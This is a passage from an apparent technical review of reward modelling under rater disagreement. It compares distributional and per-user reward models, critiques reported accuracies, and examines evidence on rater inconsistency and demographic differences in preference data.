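The loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed did worse on the same data. Its AUROC was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy at predicting preferences fell to 53.3% and 57.4%. That loss uses only which reply the rater preferred, while the new one also uses ties and the strength of each preference. Asking raters for more than a choice between two replies may therefore matter as much as predicting a distribution. The new method differs in other ways too, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap.

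An AUROC of 0.62 is still low for practical use. If 11% of pairs are divisive, and the warning scores for divisive and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then only about one in five of the tenth of pairs with the highest scores would be divisive. The AUROC is low partly because each pair has so few raters. A weak detector can still help people decide which prompts to read first, which is how Zhang and colleagues found the divisive prompts in WildBench.

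### Comparing predicted and actual ratings

Detecting a divisive reply is easier than predicting how its ratings will be distributed. Wang and colleagues tested whether their diffusion model could predict the distribution by comparing its samples with the three to five human ratings of each reply in HelpSteer2-Disagreements. They measured the difference in rating points using the Wasserstein distance, which Elle applied to survey answers.

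For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every reply. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was slightly better on the two other distance measures the team tried.

Even a perfect prediction would not bring the distance from 0.80 points down to zero, because a few people's ratings rarely match the shares among all raters. Suppose 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of all raters would give a reply the five ratings from lowest to highest. If a model predicted those shares exactly, the ratings of four randomly chosen people would still differ from its prediction by about 0.60 points on average. By this rough estimate, the diffusion model achieved about half of the possible improvement over the baseline. Some of that improvement could come from predicting the average rating well,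 which does not require predicting how much raters disagree.

The team's more distinctive result is about the shape of the distributions. They counted how often the model's draws fell into separate regions of the scale with a gap between them.

| Human ratings of helpfulness | Predictions with several peaks |
|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

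The model predicted several peaks more often when raters disagreed, but it also did so for more than a third of the replies that raters scored almost alike. Used as a yes-or-no test for telling polarised replies from those with little disagreement, a prediction of several peaks would have an AUROC of about 0.63, similar to the results of Zhang and colleagues with much simpler models. About 30% of the replies in these two groups were polarised, and the share would be about 42% among those for which the model predicted several peaks.

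Some of the apparent false alarms may be real disagreements that did not show up among three to five raters. Others could be due to sampling chance. If a smooth distribution gave the five ratings, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 2%, 3%, 15%, 45% and 35%, then about 18% of samples of 32 draws would include the lowest rating but not the one above it. Whether this matters depends on how many draws the team required before counting a region.

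Another explanation lies in the training data. The model learned from 569,000 examples from several datasets, covering 19 attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and instruction following. Each example is labelled for only some of them. A model trained on such data learns how scores differ between attributes and datasets more directly than how they differ between people. If two datasets rate similar replies by different standards, the model may learn to predict two peaks in the scores even where no individual raters disagreed.

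The sampling method could also distort the shape. At each step, the diffusion model makes two predictions, with and without the reply's hidden state, and exaggerates the difference between them. The team set the strength of this exaggeration to 7 because that gave the best benchmark results. At a strength of 1, the samples would follow the distribution the model learned, but at 7 they generally don't. If the comparison with human ratings used the same setting, some peaks may come from this exaggeration.

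Developers who only want to predict how people will split between two replies do not need to score each reply. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges to output the probability that people prefer reply B. In one version, each of 50,000 pairs had a single vote, with $y=1$ for B and $y=0$ for A. A judge that output a probability $p$ received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$. If 60% of people prefer B, an output of 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while an output of 100% gives 0.60. A judge therefore gets the highest average reward by outputting the true share, even though it is trained on only one vote per pair.

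The method worked moderately well. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the typical (root mean square) error in the predicted vote share was about 28 percentage points, compared with 33 when the team asked the original model to reason and then state a probability. Adjusting the original model's confidence with a single fitted constant reduced its error to 29 points. The team also trained a judge on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, which had an error of 31 points. They concluded that, for the same number of votes, it is better to collect one vote on each of many pairs than several votes on each of fewer pairs. However, the two trained judges differed in training method as well as data.

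All the votes in the training data came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues instructed to answer as randomly chosen personas. Their experiment shows that a judge can learn a specified distribution of opinions, but real people may disagree about different things than a simulated population does.

### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model may predict a wide distribution of ratings for two reasons. Raters may disagree, in which case collecting more ratings will measure their disagreement more precisely without reducing it. Or the model may have too few relevant examples to predict what raters will think, in which case more data would help.

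Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their models aim to capture only the spread due to hidden context, which would remain with unlimited data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets the spread both as a measure of the model's confidence and as a record of disagreement. With limited data, the output alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. A lack of data doesn't always widen the distribution either, because a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar prompt.

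Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that spread reflects more than conflicts between raters. They discarded the 30% of cases where the two best candidates' score distributions overlapped most. On a set of mathematics problems, the success rate in the remaining cases rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. These problems have checkable answers, so different values can't explain why the model was unsure. But the test doesn't isolate the spread, because two distributions also overlap when their averages are close.

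Developers can separate the two causes by training several copies of the model. The variation between the copies' averages estimates the uncertainty from limited data, and the average variance within each copy's distribution estimates the disagreement. For example, three copies that predict means of 2, 3 and 4, each with a variance of 1, have a total variance of about 1.7, of which 0.7 comes from differences between the copies. If all three instead predict a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.7, the total is the same, but all of it is predicted disagreement. More ratings would help in the first case and change little in the second. Wang and colleagues repeated their benchmark tests with ten random seeds, but the seeds changed only the noise in the draws. They would have needed to repeat the training to measure the uncertainty from limited data.

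Even a perfect separation would not distinguish raters' mistakes from conflicts of values, because hidden context includes both.

### What separate spreads leave out

A more basic objection concerns what the distributions describe. Two raters score replies A and B from 1 to 5, and their scores could come out in either of these ways:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences | A: 5, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 5 |
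| No preference | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 1, B: 1 |

In both cases, each reply gets one 5 and one 1, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. A model that correctly predicts each reply's distribution of ratings therefore gives the same output in both cases, even though the raters prefer different replies only in the first. In the second, neither rater has a preference, and their scores may differ only because Rater 1 is more generous.

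The missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between the two replies' scores across raters. The variance of the difference between the scores is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B = 8-8\rho$$

The variance is 16 when raters have opposite preferences ($\rho=-1$) and 0 when they have no preferences ($\rho=1$). A model that assumes independence uses $\rho=0$. With fixed categories, it would predict that half the raters are indifferent and a quarter favour each reply by four points, which is wrong in both cases.

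The problem is worst for models trained on separate ratings, including the five-rating model and the main version of the diffusion model. If some raters give lower marks to everything, every reply appears divisive, even when all the raters agree about which reply is better. The five-rating model's AUROC of 0.65 shows that the spread of separate ratings still contains some information about conflicts over pairs, but differences in strictness probably make the spread a weaker predictor of those conflicts.

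In direct comparisons, a rater's general strictness cancels out. A model trained on comparisons would therefore learn large spreads from the first case and small ones from the second, provided that the data record ties. But adding a third reply creates a problem. Let A and A′ be two versions of the same religious message of comfort, and B a secular reply. Raters divide sharply over A and B, so the model needs large standard deviations, but they hardly care whether they get A or A′. If A and A′ have the same mean and each has a standard deviation of 2, a model that assumes their scores are independent predicts that about 60% of raters will clearly prefer one version to the other, using the cut-off of 1.5 points that Zhang and colleagues chose. The raters disagree about whether the reply should be religious or secular, and a separate spread for each reply can't represent that.

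Zhang and colleagues partly address this problem. During training, they set the correlation between two replies to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. This reduces the predicted disagreement about near-identical replies. But the correlation can never be negative, so the model can't represent raters who want opposite replies any better than a model that treats the two scores as independent. The team couldn't calculate the correlation for new pairs, which have no votes, so they used only the means and standard deviations in their tests.

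A judge that predicts the vote share for each pair avoids the independence assumption, but it doesn't capture how strongly raters prefer one reply over the other. It would predict 50% for both cases in the table if ties count as half a vote for each reply.

Predicting a separate spread of ratings for each reply is enough to help developers avoid replies that some people would strongly dislike, which is all the test with unsafe replies required. But to choose the right reply for a particular person, a model has to connect each rater's judgments across prompts, for example by fitting a set of reward functions that each score every reply.

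## The view that each rater needs a separate reward function

A rater who chose a religious message of comfort for one prompt will probably like a prayer written for another. But a reward model that stores only a spread of scores for each reply can't use the first choice to predict the second.

A rater-conditioned reward model takes information about the rater $u$ along with the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$, and returns a score $r_u(x,y)$ that can differ from person to person. Each rater then has their own Bradley–Terry model, so a vote against the majority may follow from that rater's scores rather than being noise.

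Averaging can also produce a result that nobody wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot in a maze whose users wanted it to go to different places. A robot trained on a single reward function went to the wrong place for all of them. Distributional reward models like those Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed captured the variation in rewards but gave no way to tell which goal a particular user had.

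### Learning a person from past choices

Poddar and colleagues propose variational preference learning, which treats whatever makes a user different as an unknown vector $z$ and infers $z$ from that user's earlier choices. A language model turns each reply, together with its prompt, into a vector. For every past comparison, a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected replies, and an attention layer merges the results into a normal distribution over possible values of $z$. To score a new reply, the model draws a $z$ from this distribution, attaches it to the reply's vector and passes both through another small network, which returns the score $r(y,z)$.

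Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(\text{chosen},z) - r(\text{rejected},z)\bigr)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $q$ is the distribution inferred for the user and $p$ is a starting distribution common to everyone. The expectation is higher when the model predicts the user's choices well. The KL term measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and subtracting it discourages the model from placing a user far from everyone else on slim evidence.

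The training data need only record which comparisons came from the same person. A new user answers two to eight comparisons from a fixed survey. $q$ also measures the model's uncertainty about the user, so developers can pick the questions that would reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted a simpler idea from recommendation systems. They assume that everyone's reward function is a mixture of the same few functions $R_1, \dots, R_K$:

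$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_{u,k} = 1$$

A frozen, existing reward model supplies the hidden state of each reply. A learned matrix turns the 4,096 numbers in that state into $K$ scores, and only the weights on those scores differ between users. Training fits the matrix and all the users' weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is averaged within each user first so that users with many comparisons don't dominate. For a new user, only the $K$ weights have to be fitted, so a handful of comparisons may be enough.

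For example, with $K=2$, a religious message might score 3 on the first function and 0 on the second, while a secular message scores 0 on the first and 3 on the second. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the religious message 2.4 and the secular one 0.6, so they have an 86% chance of choosing the religious one. Swapping the weights reduces that to 14%. In practice, nobody names the functions in advance, so one of them might track religion, length or something people have no word for.

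*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ban on negative weights can increase the number of reward functions needed. With only one function ($K=1$), every user has the same reward function, so two users with opposite tastes need two functions, one the negative of the other. In a simulated population, LoRe with one function predicted only 51% of choices. A variant that allowed negative weights predicted 89% with one function, and LoRe needed two to match it.

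### Keeping the person in words or in the network

A reward model can also represent a user with a paragraph of text. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) starts by showing a language model one of the user's past comparisons without revealing which reply the user chose. The model explains which reply the user might prefer and then guesses, and the method discards every explanation that led to a wrong guess. After ten rounds on random subsets of the comparisons, the method keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.

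The language model uses these explanations to write a persona $\pi_u$, a short description of what the user seems to value. Ten more rounds, with the persona in the prompt, select the past comparisons $D_u$ that help prediction most. A language-model judge, or a reward model trained to use such text, then uses $\pi_u$ and $D_u$ to evaluate new replies, giving the score $r(x,y \mid \pi_u, D_u)$. A new user has to supply about 5 to 15 comparisons.

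People can read and correct a persona that describes them, which they can't do with a vector. Personas can also be checked directly, because PRISM's participants had written down what they wanted from an AI system. Another language model compared personas with these statements and labeled 56% of true pairs as matches, compared with 46–47% of pairs with a randomly chosen participant. The personas therefore capture something about the individual, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

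Past comparisons in a prompt may not work as intended, however. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on simulated users' past comparisons, in ways that should have reversed the model's prediction. The prediction stayed the same in about 86% of the cases that reward models had originally got right. The models did use the examples, since including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 50% to nearly 100%, but they may have relied on cues such as the topics a user asked about instead of which reply the user chose. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

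Their remedy is to write each past comparison into the network's weights just before scoring. In selected layers, the method takes the internal activations at the end of the chosen reply, $k^+$, and of the rejected one, $k^-$, and changes a weight matrix $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $v$ is a vector derived from the reward head, which represents the direction that raises the score. In a simplified network with a single layer, the score of a new reply with activation $k$ changes by

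$$\Delta r = \eta\,\|v\|^2 \sum_i \bigl(k_i^+ - k_i^-\bigr)\cdot k$$

The reply's reward rises if it resembles what the user chose and falls if it resembles what the user rejected. Suppose activations had just two entries, for religious and secular content, and the user chose a reply with (1, 0) over one with (0, 1). The reward would rise by 0.8 for a prayer with (0.9, 0.1) and fall by 0.8 for a secular reply with (0.1, 0.9). If the user had made the opposite choice, both changes would be reversed.

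In the experiments, each user supplied four past comparisons. The update needs no further training. Swapping the labels reversed the prediction 78% of the time.

### What the reported gains measure

The next table compares how often each method predicted a user's choice with how often a model or prompt without personalisation did so in the same experiment. The datasets and base models differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

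| Method | Test users | Not personalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 2 simulated | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Latent vector | 4 simulated | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Shared functions (LoRe) | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Shared functions (LoRe) | 40 real, rating summaries | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Shared functions (LoRe) | 1,286 real, from PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Written persona | 89 real, from Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 62.0% |
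| Written persona | 378 real, from PRISM | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| Test-time update | 2 simulated | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| Test-time update | 4 simulated | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Test-time update | 120 simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% |

The largest gains come from the test with two simulated users, which is almost ideally suited to personalisation. Poddar and colleagues built it from a dataset that scores replies on several qualities. One user always prefers the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one, and pairs on which the two users agree were removed. If both users contribute equally, no single reward function can predict more than 50% of their choices correctly. A gain of 25 points therefore shows that a method can tell two opposed users apart, but it doesn't measure how often real people are so opposed.

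LoRe's simulated users fit the method even more closely. Bose and colleagues defined each user's reward in the form LoRe assumes, as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

The LoRe results for real raters are unreliable for a different reason. LoRe's released code formatted each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could distinguish them without learning anything about preferences. Eldagla and colleagues found the error and report, from private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that it affected the published accuracies. When they fixed it in their own run, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the reward model that LoRe starts from. This drop is reason enough not to rely on the published accuracies, although it doesn't establish the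 correct values for the table.

The persona results also come from real people, and the gains are modest. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models, the method beat the best rival prompt by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each figure. The accuracies are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. They also fine-tuned an ordinary 70-billion-parameter reward model on data from the two sources. Without personalisation, it reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, and adding personas raised these figures by less than a point. Knowing what this population generally likes helped more than having a description of each individual, although the fine-tuned model had the advantage of thousands of training examples.

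The test-time method beat the strongest competing method by up to 5.85 points, again with simulated users only. In the same experiments, variational preference learning scored just 50.2% on the two-user test. Wang and colleagues used different base models from the original study, so both results may be right, but a method that drops from 75% to chance when the setup changes may be hard to use in practice.

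These methods can recover separate reward functions when researchers have built clear differences into the users. It is much less certain whether per-user terms improve predictions for real raters, and later tests have been discouraging.

### Matching the votes without knowing the voters

Each of these methods has to know which choices came from the same person, and many datasets don't record that. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for a small set of reward functions that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that its functions split on each pair as the raters do. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the set predicts that the share of raters who prefer A to B is

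$$\hat p(A,B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\bigr]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if function $j$ scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The set's error is the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over all pairs, where $p$ is the true share.

A fairly small set of reward functions can be accurate for a population of any size, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can. If developers could pick $k$ raters at random and give their true reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. So some set of 25 functions has a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. This shows that such a set exists, but developers can't build it this way because nobody can observe a rater's true function.

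In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward model at a time. They fine-tune the first on the vote shares, using squared error. They then calculate the remaining error on each pair, train another model on these errors, add it to the set and refit all the weights. For example, if six raters prefer A and four prefer B, a first function that favours A predicts a share of 1 for A when the true share is 0.6. The remaining error of −0.4 pushes the next function towards B, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then match the vote.

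The team built sets of up to eight reward functions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using four datasets that include MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They compared the sets' error on unseen prompts with the lowest possible error for a single function that always picks a winner. When raters split 60–40 on a pair, such a function is off by at least 40 percentage points, a squared error of 0.16. On MultiPref, where an average of 63% of raters sided with the majority, a function that always picks the majority's choice still has a squared error of at least $0.37^2 \approx 0.14$. Sets of two to four functions had a lower error than this limit, and the gains levelled off at around six.

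Beating that limit doesn't show that several reward functions predict votes better than one well-calibrated score. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also gives probabilities, and one that predicted 60% on the 60–40 pair would have no error. The limit applies to a function that always picks a winner. That comparison makes sense if the reward functions will be used to train assistants with a weak drift penalty, because such an assistant nearly always writes the higher-scoring reply.

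The functions in each set also ranked new replies differently, which Halpern and colleagues take as a sign that they capture distinct preferences. Some of these differences could be error, though, since the procedure trains each new function on the mistakes of the earlier ones. To confirm that a function represents somebody's point of view, researchers would have to find raters whose choices it predicts across many prompts.

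### Two camps that pair votes can't reveal

Even a perfectly calibrated set may contain no view that any rater holds. Suppose half the raters rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. The raters then split 50–50 on every pair. They would also split 50–50 on every pair if all six possible rankings were equally common, so no method can distinguish the two populations using vote shares alone, however many votes it has.

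The difference matters for what an assistant offers. With two camps, offering X to one half and Z to the other gives all the raters their favourite, and Y is nobody's first choice, but if all six rankings are equally common, a third of the raters like Y best.

A third population makes the problem worse. If half the raters rank the replies Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y, every pair is again split evenly. A training procedure could therefore learn reward functions for these two rankings from the original two camps' votes with zero error. Neither function would put X first for the raters who like it best.

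A second answer from each rater would settle the matter. Take the raters who prefer X to Y and ask whether they prefer Y to Z:

| Population | Share who also prefer Y to Z |
|---|---|
| Half X, Y, Z and half Z, Y, X | 100% |
| All six rankings equally common | 33% |
| Half Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y | 0% |

Halpern and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to match the votes, not to reconstruct hidden groups, and they note that full rankings, or questions that ask raters to pick the best of several replies, would reveal more.

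### Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

Developers could train one reward function for each demographic group, which would avoid inferring anything about individuals. The usual objection is that a person's demographic group is a poor guide to their values. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Dividing raters into smaller groups also leaves too little data for each group.

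In the persona study, a 70-billion-parameter judge predicted 53.9% of choices on PRISM when its prompt included the user's demographic details, slightly fewer than when it had no personal information. It predicted 57.8% with the best prompt based on past choices, which contained selected comparisons but no persona. The reverse was true of the 3-billion-parameter judge, which did better with demographic details (55.0%) than with past choices (52.2%), perhaps because inferring a preference from examples is harder than using a stated trait.

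None of the four personalised designs requires demographic data, so in that sense they meet the objection. But past choices are ambiguous too. Someone who picked a secular reply may have picked it because it was shorter. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution, and with only a few comparisons, a preference for a style can easily be mistaken for a conviction. People may also apply different standards in different settings, so a user who wants religious comfort after a death may not want it in an answer about medication. A reward function that takes the prompt into account can represent this in principle, but five comparisons will rarely cover both cases.

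### Deciding whose function to use

Another objection is that separate reward functions only postpone the hard decision, because someone must still choose which one the assistant follows. For a private assistant, the obvious choice is the user's own. Halpern and colleagues describe three other options, in which each reward function trains its own assistant. The system can show all the assistants' replies or merge them into one statement, select the assistant that best fits the user's declared preference, or pick an assistant at random according to the weights.

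These options differ in how often users get the reply they want. Suppose 60% of users want reply A and 40% want B. If the assistant always writes A, 60% of users get what they want. Choosing at random in those proportions gives each group its share over many requests, but on average users get the reply they want only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Following each user's own reward function could raise that to 100% if the function is right. Showing both replies also serves everyone, but gives them more to read.

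Combining the functions into a single score brings back the problem of comparing how strongly different people feel. Pairwise comparisons don't fix the scale of anyone's rewards, so a user whose scores range from 0 to 100 would outweigh one whose scores range from 0 to 1. Poddar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained robots for several users at once. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others, which amounts to a Borda count for one person. This puts everyone's scores between 0 and 1, but the low-income student who badly needs to hear about a grant again counts no more than the user who finds it mildly irrelevant.

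Still, postponing the decision about how to combine raters is useful. Training a single reward function combines their judgments by a rule that few developers choose deliberately. With separate functions, developers can compare several rules, see which raters lose under each, and change the rule without collecting new ratings.

There may be some reward functions that no assistant should follow. Halpern and colleagues proved that developers can remove extreme functions, meaning those that disagree with raters far more often than the best possible function does, from a calibrated set with a limited loss of accuracy. The guarantee is weak where people are deeply divided. On MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of votes. If the set's typical error is 10 points, a function would have to disagree with more than 100% of votes to count as extreme under their definition, so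 no function would qualify for removal.

Following each user's own reward function also has risks. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised systems may tell people what they want to hear and amplify extreme views, and they recommend enforcing fixed ethical rules alongside any personal reward. Partly for this reason, Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of functions to one per person. They suggest that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than matching the population. Under both proposals, the developer has to decide which choices no individual's reward function can control.

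## How much rater disagreement is about values

How much of its raters' disagreement a reward model should preserve depends on why they disagree. If raters mostly choose inconsistently, averaging their votes makes sense, and a separate reward function for each person would mainly store noise. If they differ in taste, averaging makes replies less appealing to some users, but anyone who wants shorter replies can ask for them. The loss is more serious when raters hold different values, because users may never learn that the assistant favors one side.

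On ordinary prompts, most visible disagreement concerns style or unclear tasks, and an unknown share of it is inconsistency. Conflicts over values make up a minority of the disagreement, but their share is larger on prompts likely to provoke them.

### How often raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, also counted slight preferences and found raters on opposite sides in 46% of MultiPref pairs.

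They also concluded that disagreement is often clearly clustered or polarised. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings of the same reply differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, fell into separate clusters in 28%, and included both low and high scores in 24%. In MultiPref, judgments fell into separate clusters for 37% of pairs.

With so few ratings per reply, though, chance alone can produce these figures. Suppose every reply has the same single-peaked distribution of ratings, with probabilities of 3%, 6%, 16%, 45% and 30% from lowest to highest. If three raters are drawn at random, their highest and lowest ratings will differ by at least two points 44% of the time. Their ratings will have an unused score between them 28% of the time, and will include both one of the two lowest scores and one of the two highest 23% of the time. All three results nearly match HelpSteer2, although this population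 has no opposing camps. The MultiPref figure has a similar weakness, because two raters who slightly prefer different replies leave a gap in the middle of the scale if nobody declares a tie.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out what raters disagree about, Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
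| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the system's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%. The four style causes (length, format, taste and complexity) account for half of the labels in MultiPref and two-thirds in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues group the next four rows under refusals, which account for 28% of the labels in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2.

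The samples were small. The team developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each to check their agreement, which was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With 100 pairs, a measured share of 16% is compatible with a true share from about 10% to 24%.

The table still allows a rough estimate of how often disagreement involves values, if refusals other than those about the system's abilities are used as a proxy. In MultiPref, the three remaining refusal rows cover between 20% of diverging pairs (if they overlap completely) and 41% (if they never overlap). This is 8% to 16% of the whole dataset, compared with about 1% in HelpSteer2.

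The difference between the datasets probably reflects their prompts more than their raters. MultiPref includes some of the provocative prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

A larger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies. When one reply has 356 words and the other 53, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but the raters may have had no firm preference and chosen almost at random. Noise could therefore be more common than the low figures for errors suggest.

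### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same people twice gives a more direct measure of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored personal information, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

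A rater who picks a usual favourite 80% of the time would be this consistent, because two independent judgments would match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. If four raters had identical values and were this consistent, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. That is more than the 46% of MultiPref pairs with raters on opposite sides, although MultiPref's raters could also declare ties, which lowers its figure. If MultiPref's raters are as inconsistent as these ten, inconsistency alone could therefore produce as much disagreement as MultiPref contains. Nobody knows whether they are. The ten raters judged how replies used their own memories, which may be unusually difficult.

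In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar contradictions in existing data. When one person in PRISM had scored nearly the same prompt and reply more than once, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, but the team used a looser definition of similarity there. On three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the team judged equivalent in meaning, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in other words.

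The team then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave widely different scores to the same prompt and reply. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. One rater scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have thought it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

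The researchers selected cases with large differences, so these examples show that contradictions happen, but not how common each kind is. PRISM's raters often scored several replies side by side, so a greeting's score may depend on the replies next to it.

Discarding inconsistent raters can also discard a point of view. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But the filter may also remove permissive raters partly because of their values, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while a more permissive rater uses more of the scale.

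### Differences between groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that people from different groups gave different ratings on average, at least on prompts about gender, so their disagreement was not only noise. The team recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers got varied replies by sometimes telling the language model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

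Men rated replies as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People in their fifties found the replies 41% less helpful than the youngest adults did. The analysis adjusted for the participants' other traits.

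The differences are probably smaller than these percentages suggest. The statistical model estimates odds, so the percentages presumably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If 50% of women would rate a reply at or above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds for men would mean that 45% of men would do so. The 44% difference in emotional awareness would raise a 50% share of raters to 59%.

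People within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Group membership therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement, which could come from individual values or from noise.

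Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness but not for helpfulness, so general leniency can't easily explain the pattern. Still, people may have understood "emotionally aware" differently, even though the survey defined it.

Ali and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect trained models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. They fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups and scored the output with GPT-4o-mini. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, as did training on White instead of Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered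 toxicity by 3.5 points. The effects are small but statistically significant, so models can learn group-level differences even from individual ratings that are only weakly consistent.

Another experiment compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much the fine-tuned models' toxicity scores changed from those of the original models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
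|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative. But each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating also provided more training data, while requiring unanimity left very little.

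Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it gives each reply a single label, as a majority vote does. If three raters score a reply 1, 1 and 4, the majority vote is 1 and the average is 2, so the third rater still affects the label. The benefit therefore seems to come from using everyone's rating, whether or not the data preserves the disagreement. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the models reflected minority views any better.

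### When several replies are acceptable

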